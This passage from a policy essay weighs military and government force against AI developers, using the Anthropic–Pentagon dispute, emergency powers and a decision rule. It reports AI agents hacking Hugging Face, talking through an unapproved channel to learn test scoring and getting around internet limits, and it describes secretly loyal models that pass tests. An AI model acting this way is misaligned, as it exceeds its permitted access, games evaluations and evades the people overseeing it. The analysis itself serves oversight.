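Shared command can restrain an intervener or leave everyone unable to act, depending on what happens when the partners disagree. In occupied Germany, the four Allied commanders had to agree unanimously on questions that concerned the whole country. When they could not, each did as he liked in his own zone. In Austria, after June 1946, most laws passed by the elected parliament took effect unless all four powers objected within 31 days, so disagreement among the occupiers helped the Austrians govern themselves.

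Under the MIRI draft, deadlock helps the attacker, since an attack may begin without a vote and continue unless the council agrees it was wrong. Requiring attacks to stop after a few days unless the council approved them would reverse this. The attacker might then have to leave a real danger half destroyed because China or the United States objected for unrelated reasons. But a strike on a data centre takes hours, so the rule would mostly restrain long campaigns, which is where earlier interventions went wrong.

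The draft's most valuable feature is that its training limits also apply to the enforcers. Leopold's promises at Berlin had no working inspectorate behind them, whereas American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's data centres. However, Scher and colleagues would let sensitive military and intelligence sites be monitored less invasively, and a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project there. They also mention an option they left out of the draft, in which the United States and China would install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large clusters. This could bind both enforcers without a war, but a hacker or a panicking official could misuse the switches.

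Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but they expect a far greater danger of authoritarianism without a ban. They fear that between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. If the AI race is heading there, the ban is better for accountable government despite its flaws. But the ban would not make either enforcing country more accountable than it is now, and most of the world's people live outside both countries.

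### When the feared loss is extinction

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. A commenter discussing *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought nearly everyone would reject Yudkowsky's plan if the risk were about 1%, and accept it at 50% or more. These figures describe the risk from AI as a whole, but the decision rule for a single attack depends on the risk from that target, which may be much smaller.

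Suppose a suspicious data centre has a 2% chance of causing human extinction, and an attack has a 25% chance of preventing this for good. The attack lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 40 million lives on average, so the rule would justify a war that killed 30 million. If H also includes everyone who might be born in future, it becomes so large that almost any number of deaths looks acceptable.

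The mistake is to let H grow while treating the harms of force as fixed. An attack might start a nuclear war, and its enforcers might gain power that nobody could ever take back. Both could also destroy much of the future. Let r be the chance that the project causes extinction, s the chance that an attack prevents it, and w the chance that the attack starts a nuclear war. Suppose such a war would be a fraction f as bad as extinction, and permanent unaccountable rule a fraction g as bad. C now covers only the other direct costs. Force is worth using if

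rsH > wfH + (q1 − q0)gH + C.

Dividing by H gives

rs > wf + (q1 − q0)g + C/H.

As H grows, C/H approaches zero, but the terms for nuclear war and unaccountable rule don't change. In the example, the left side, rs, is 0.5%. If w is 3% and f is one-eighth, wf is about 0.38%. If the attack also raises the chance of permanent unaccountable rule by one percentage point, and g is a quarter, that adds 0.25%. The right side is then at least 0.63%, so the attack is not worth making however large H is. If r were 4% instead of 2%, the left side would be 1% and the attack would probably be justified.

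Supporters of a ban can reply that one unpunished violation would encourage others, so an attack protects the whole agreement and the benefit of attacking is larger than rs. That may be true, but a policy of attacking violators repeats the risks with each attack. If each attack had a 3% chance of causing a nuclear war, ten attacks would have a 26% chance of causing at least one such war. An attack on a harmless project would also give other states a reason to leave the agreement or hide their work.

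All of these numbers are invented, and real officials would have little better information. Doubling r reverses the answer, and under the MIRI draft the state that wants to attack would estimate r itself. Other members might not see its reasons until after it had attacked the data centre.

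## Government force against an AI developer or a rogue deployment at home

A government can stop an AI company on its own territory without a military attack. It can send police with a warrant, put its own officials in charge, or threaten the company's customers. The people affected have courts and often elections to protect them, so the aftermath might be better than it has been when governments used force abroad. But a government that gains new powers or seizes an AI system can also use them against the people who are supposed to hold it to account.

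### States of emergency

The closest statistical evidence comes from research on states of emergency, in which a government responds to a crisis by setting aside some of the usual limits on its power. In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that autocratization, a decline in a country's democratic qualities, was 59% more likely under a state of emergency. In a revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), they explain that emergencies suit a leader who wants more power because the constitution itself lets him bypass parliament and the courts, so his actions still look lawful.

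The 59% is a relative increase. If 5% of democracies declined in an ordinary year, for example, about 8% would decline in a year of emergency. Over five years, the chance of decline would be about 34% under an emergency and about 23% without one, so most democracies would not decline even in a long emergency.

The harder problem is reverse causation. A leader who is already weakening the courts may declare an emergency to weaken them further, in which case democratic decline led to the emergency. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge this by comparing emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. Turkey shows how hard it is to tell whether an emergency caused the decline or resulted from it. After a failed coup in July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, and won a referendum that greatly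 expanded his powers. But his government had been jailing journalists and pressuring judges for years before the coup attempt.

The crisis may also cause both the emergency declaration and the decline, since frightened voters may accept harsh measures even without a declaration. A better test would compare democracies that faced similar crises under different rules. Rooney (2019), in *Emergency powers in democratic states*, coded the formal emergency rules of all democracies from 1800 to 2012. Most such rules are older than the crises in which leaders use them, so those leaders' ambitions usually cannot explain the rules. But countries that wrote strong emergency powers into their constitutions may have been less stable to begin with.

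Counting emergency declarations can also miss much of the damage to accountable government. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how presidential orders in India added up to undeclared rule by decree. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly by speeding up the growth of the state and corrupting democratic politics, and less through emergency powers. If that is right, the main danger after a raid on an AI company would be what the government kept, such as a surveillance system or the company's model, even if the emergency ended on time.

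### Truman and the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike over pay, and President Harry Truman feared a shortage of weapons. On 8 April, hours before the strike was due to start, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next day, and Congress neither approved nor ended it.

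Truman could instead have used the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 to ask a court to delay the strike for 80 days. When Congress passed that law, it considered letting presidents seize plants but decided against it. The steel companies sued. In the trial court, a government lawyer argued that the Constitution limited the powers of Congress and the courts but not those of the president. The judge ruled for the companies at the end of April.

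On 2 June the Supreme Court agreed with him by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to give such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized Truman's order. Truman returned the mills that day. The workers then struck for 53 days. Truman asked Congress for the power to seize the mills again, and it refused.

The court ended a wartime seizure after 55 days, and President Truman obeyed. This was easier because the companies could afford good lawyers, Congress had never authorised the seizure, and Truman had already announced that he would not run again. He also accepted that the court could overrule him.

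A steel mill is also easy to give back. Officials who held an AI company's servers for 55 days could copy its models, and returning the servers would not undo that. A judge could order them to delete the copies, but someone would have to check every computer that might hold one. A court ruling before the seizure would therefore protect an AI developer much better than one two months later.

### Anthropic's two refusals

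In 2026 the American government put heavy pressure on Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The government objected that the company would not let the military use Claude in certain ways, and was not trying to stop a dangerous experiment.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic, Claude's developer, permit "all lawful uses" of it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's response. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without people, and that surveillance law did not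 account for what AI could do. He offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

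Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some of them, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the change. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred everyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. On 3 March he made the designation formal under two laws.

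### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that the elected president and Congress should set the rules for war and surveillance, not an unelected executive such as Amodei. If a company can add its own limits to those in the law, it gains some control over military policy without answering to the public. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier reserving control over lawful military uses of a system the military depends on. The Pentagon also had a practical worry. One of its officials, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had proposed that commanders call the company in real time if they needed an exception to its restrictions.

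Anthropic's side can answer that the military did not have to buy Claude. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, so its refusal did not stop the government from doing anything lawful. The demand for "all lawful uses" protects citizens only as far as the law does. If AI allows a kind of surveillance that legislators never considered, that surveillance may be lawful because nobody has banned it yet.

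The two sides' arguments are partly compatible. Elected officials should decide how the military fights, and a private company should be free to refuse to sell the government a particular service. The problem arises when officials punish the company for refusing.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., because challenges to each designation went to a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for the company, finding that the measures were unlawful retaliation for its public criticism and that the government had denied it the chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole written case was a four-page memorandum in which Michael called Anthropic hostile and warned that it might disable Claude in the middle of a war. Lin found that Anthropic could not access the models once they were on military systems. She also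 noted that Michael had written to Amodei the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Lin granted a permanent injunction but left the department free to choose another supplier. The steel case supported the injunction because it had established that courts can stop officials from carrying out a president's unlawful order, even when the president is not a party to the lawsuit. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown it clearly enough.

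The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

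| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was a bad motive needed? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish the company's speech | Because the company refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

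Much of the disagreement is over the wording of the two laws. The 2018 act covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the reason for the training. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant to protect the government from sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that was open about its safety restrictions.

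The courts also judged the technical risk differently. By the September ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that the company trained the model and might supply updates. Updates do give Anthropic influence, since it could build a new restriction into the next version, but the department tests each new model before using it and can reject one that refuses too much. Lin had also considered a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

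In October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the company, arguing that the department announced its decision first and found reasons later (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,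 2026). In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 act remains in force, and defence contractors must still comply with it.

### What the pressure was for

The declared harm changed during the dispute. In March, Michael's memorandum warned of sabotage. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". His examples, battlefield management and weapons development, are much broader than the two restrictions that Lin described. The same article cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

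The government could have ended its reliance on Claude by cancelling its contracts, without the wider boycott. The boycott probably made refusal expensive for Anthropic and for any other company that was watching. Anthropic, which was worth almost $2 trillion when it went public in November, could afford to fight. A small developer that depended on defence contracts would probably have dropped the restrictions.

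Officials who can punish companies for unsafe AI systems can use the same power to punish them for safeguards the officials dislike. The officials who used this power in 2026 wanted fewer limits on what the state could do with AI, including to its own citizens. Other officials might have used it against a reckless company, but the D.C. Circuit reads the 2018 act as making no distinction between these uses.

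### Coups with few accomplices

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how an unaccountable group might use advanced AI to seize power. A coup has always needed many helpers, any of whom can refuse or warn others, but AI systems might do the helpers' jobs instead.

If a plot needs 100 people and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI reduces the number of people needed to five, that chance rises to about 77%.

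Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. In the first, a head of state or company boss openly makes AI systems loyal to himself instead of to the law, perhaps by replacing officials with them. In the second, someone secretly trains a system to be loyal to them. The system behaves normally in tests, then serves that person once the army or the civil service depends on it, and it might pass the loyalty on to later systems it helps build. In the third, a small group has exclusive access to AI that is far better at planning, hacking or designing weapons than anything its opponents have.

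Seizing a developer could give a government exclusive access to the most capable models, which often exist inside a company for some time before outsiders can use them. Anthropic, for example, briefed officials on its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, before anyone outside the company could use it. If soldiers took over a company at such a moment to stop a dangerous release, their commander would control a system that parliament, the courts and the press did not have, and could order the engineers to remove its safeguards. Hegseth's threatened use of the Defense Production Act against Anthropic would also have removed restrictions, but it would not have given him exclusive access, because Anthropic's other customers would have kept Claude.

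But leaving the technology alone is also dangerous, because a company's leaders could use all three routes themselves. They choose how to train the system, have it before anyone else, and could hide a loyalty in it before selling it to the army. Voters cannot remove them, and although shareholders sometimes can, they may care more about profits than about the constitution, and some founders control most of the shareholder votes. Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" was self-serving, but it would be a good argument against a company that alone controlled the most powerful AI.

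Competition reduces both dangers. Anthropic's refusal did not leave the military without AI, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. No single company therefore had a veto over the government. But one company's refusal is also weak protection for citizens, since officials can buy from a competitor. Laws against specific uses, such as mass surveillance, would bind the government and every supplier.

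### The break-in at Hugging Face

A rogue deployment is an AI system running without its operator's authorisation or outside the operator's effective control. OpenAI had one in July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents it was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, later reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

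Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. Stronger legal powers might not have shortened that delay, because a government cannot order a company to switch off its agents until somebody knows whose agents they are. Rules requiring companies to keep good records and report incidents quickly might have helped more than a power to raid them.

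OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published reports on 26 August. OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the company. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed that it was investigating several AI developers, though the news site Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. At the end of the month, OpenAI and five other companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in which they promised internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it.

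The response was quite good for an incident in which the company cooperated. OpenAI published what it had found, and outsiders checked some of it. But the company itself chose how long to pause, and outside investigators probably could not have done their work without its help. On 20 September another of its agents got around limits on internet access during training, and OpenAI announced a much broader pause. A company that cared less about its reputation might have kept going, and the accord would not have stopped it.

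### Switching a system off without taking it over

For such a company, a government could use a narrow shutdown order, which is closer to closing an unsafe factory than to overthrowing a government. Officials would cut power or network access to particular machines, leave the company's managers in place, and seal the model and its records so that nobody could copy or run them. If the order turned out to be a mistake, the company could restart.

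Under the decision rule, a shutdown can be better than a seizure even if it removes less of the danger. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rogue system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the losses are 1000 from the catastrophe (H), 500 from unaccountable rule (G), and 2 directly from either operation (C).

| | Narrow shutdown | Seizure of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe afterwards | 1% | 0.8% |
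| Harm prevented | 10 | 12 |
| Added chance of unaccountable rule | 0.2 points | 3 points |
| Cost of that added chance, plus C | 3 | 17 |

Of the shutdown and the seizure, only the shutdown is worth ordering. But if the system had already copied itself to computers elsewhere, a shutdown might lower the chance of catastrophe only to 1.8%, preventing a harm of 2 while causing a harm of 3. Officials would also want to search other data centres, perhaps thousands, so the operation would no longer be narrow.

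An official who can shut down a company's main product can also use that power to demand favours, just as Hegseth tried to get new contract terms by threatening a designation. A shutdown may be less reversible than it looks, because a hospital or bank that relied on the system may suffer permanent damage before getting it back.

### Comparing the safeguards

Court approval is the most familiar protection. It forces officials to give a reason to someone who does not work for them, and it can stop a mistaken operation before anyone has copied a model. But a judge may need days to understand a technical claim, and a rogue system might spread in hours. In an emergency, American law on foreign-intelligence surveillance lets officials begin surveillance without a court order if they apply for one within seven days. A similar rule could let officials shut down an AI system at once but require a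 judge's approval before they open, copy or use it.

Courts can reach different conclusions, as they did in the Anthropic cases, and judges often defer to the executive during a war. Judges also need a law with clear limits. If Congress writes a law that covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, even a careful judge may have few limits to enforce.

A sunset clause is meant to keep a temporary power from becoming permanent, but it works only if someone other than the user of the power has to renew it. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. Lührmann and Rooney warned in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy* that Trump's emergency at the Mexican border could lead to further democratic decline. Both houses of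 Congress voted to end that emergency in 2019, but Trump vetoed the resolution and Congress could not gather the two-thirds majority to override him. An AI shutdown order should instead end within days or weeks unless a court or the legislature extends it.

Outside auditors can find things that judges and legislators would miss, such as a hidden loyalty in a model or a secret copy of one. They would have to examine the government's systems as well as the company's. They have no power to stop what they find, and an auditor that either side could fire might investigate less thoroughly. Good methods for detecting hidden loyalties may not exist yet, so an audit that found none would be weak evidence that there are none.

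The Anthropic dispute provides the best argument for separating the power to stop a system from the power to use it. As a customer, the Pentagon wanted Claude without restrictions. It also decided whether the company was a security risk and enforced the penalty, so it could gain from its own finding. A separate safety agency that built no weapons and had no right to keep the models it shut down would have had less reason to invent a danger. The law could also forbid the military from obtaining a sealed model or hiring the company to run it during a shutdown.

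Under this separation, a civilian agency would understand some threats less well than soldiers and spies do, and it might act too slowly because it gained nothing from acting. The separation could also fail if the president controlled both bodies. Trump's order on 27 February reached every federal agency at once, and several began to comply within hours. To refuse such an order, the head of a safety agency would need a fixed term, a budget the president could not cut alone, and a court willing to protect both.
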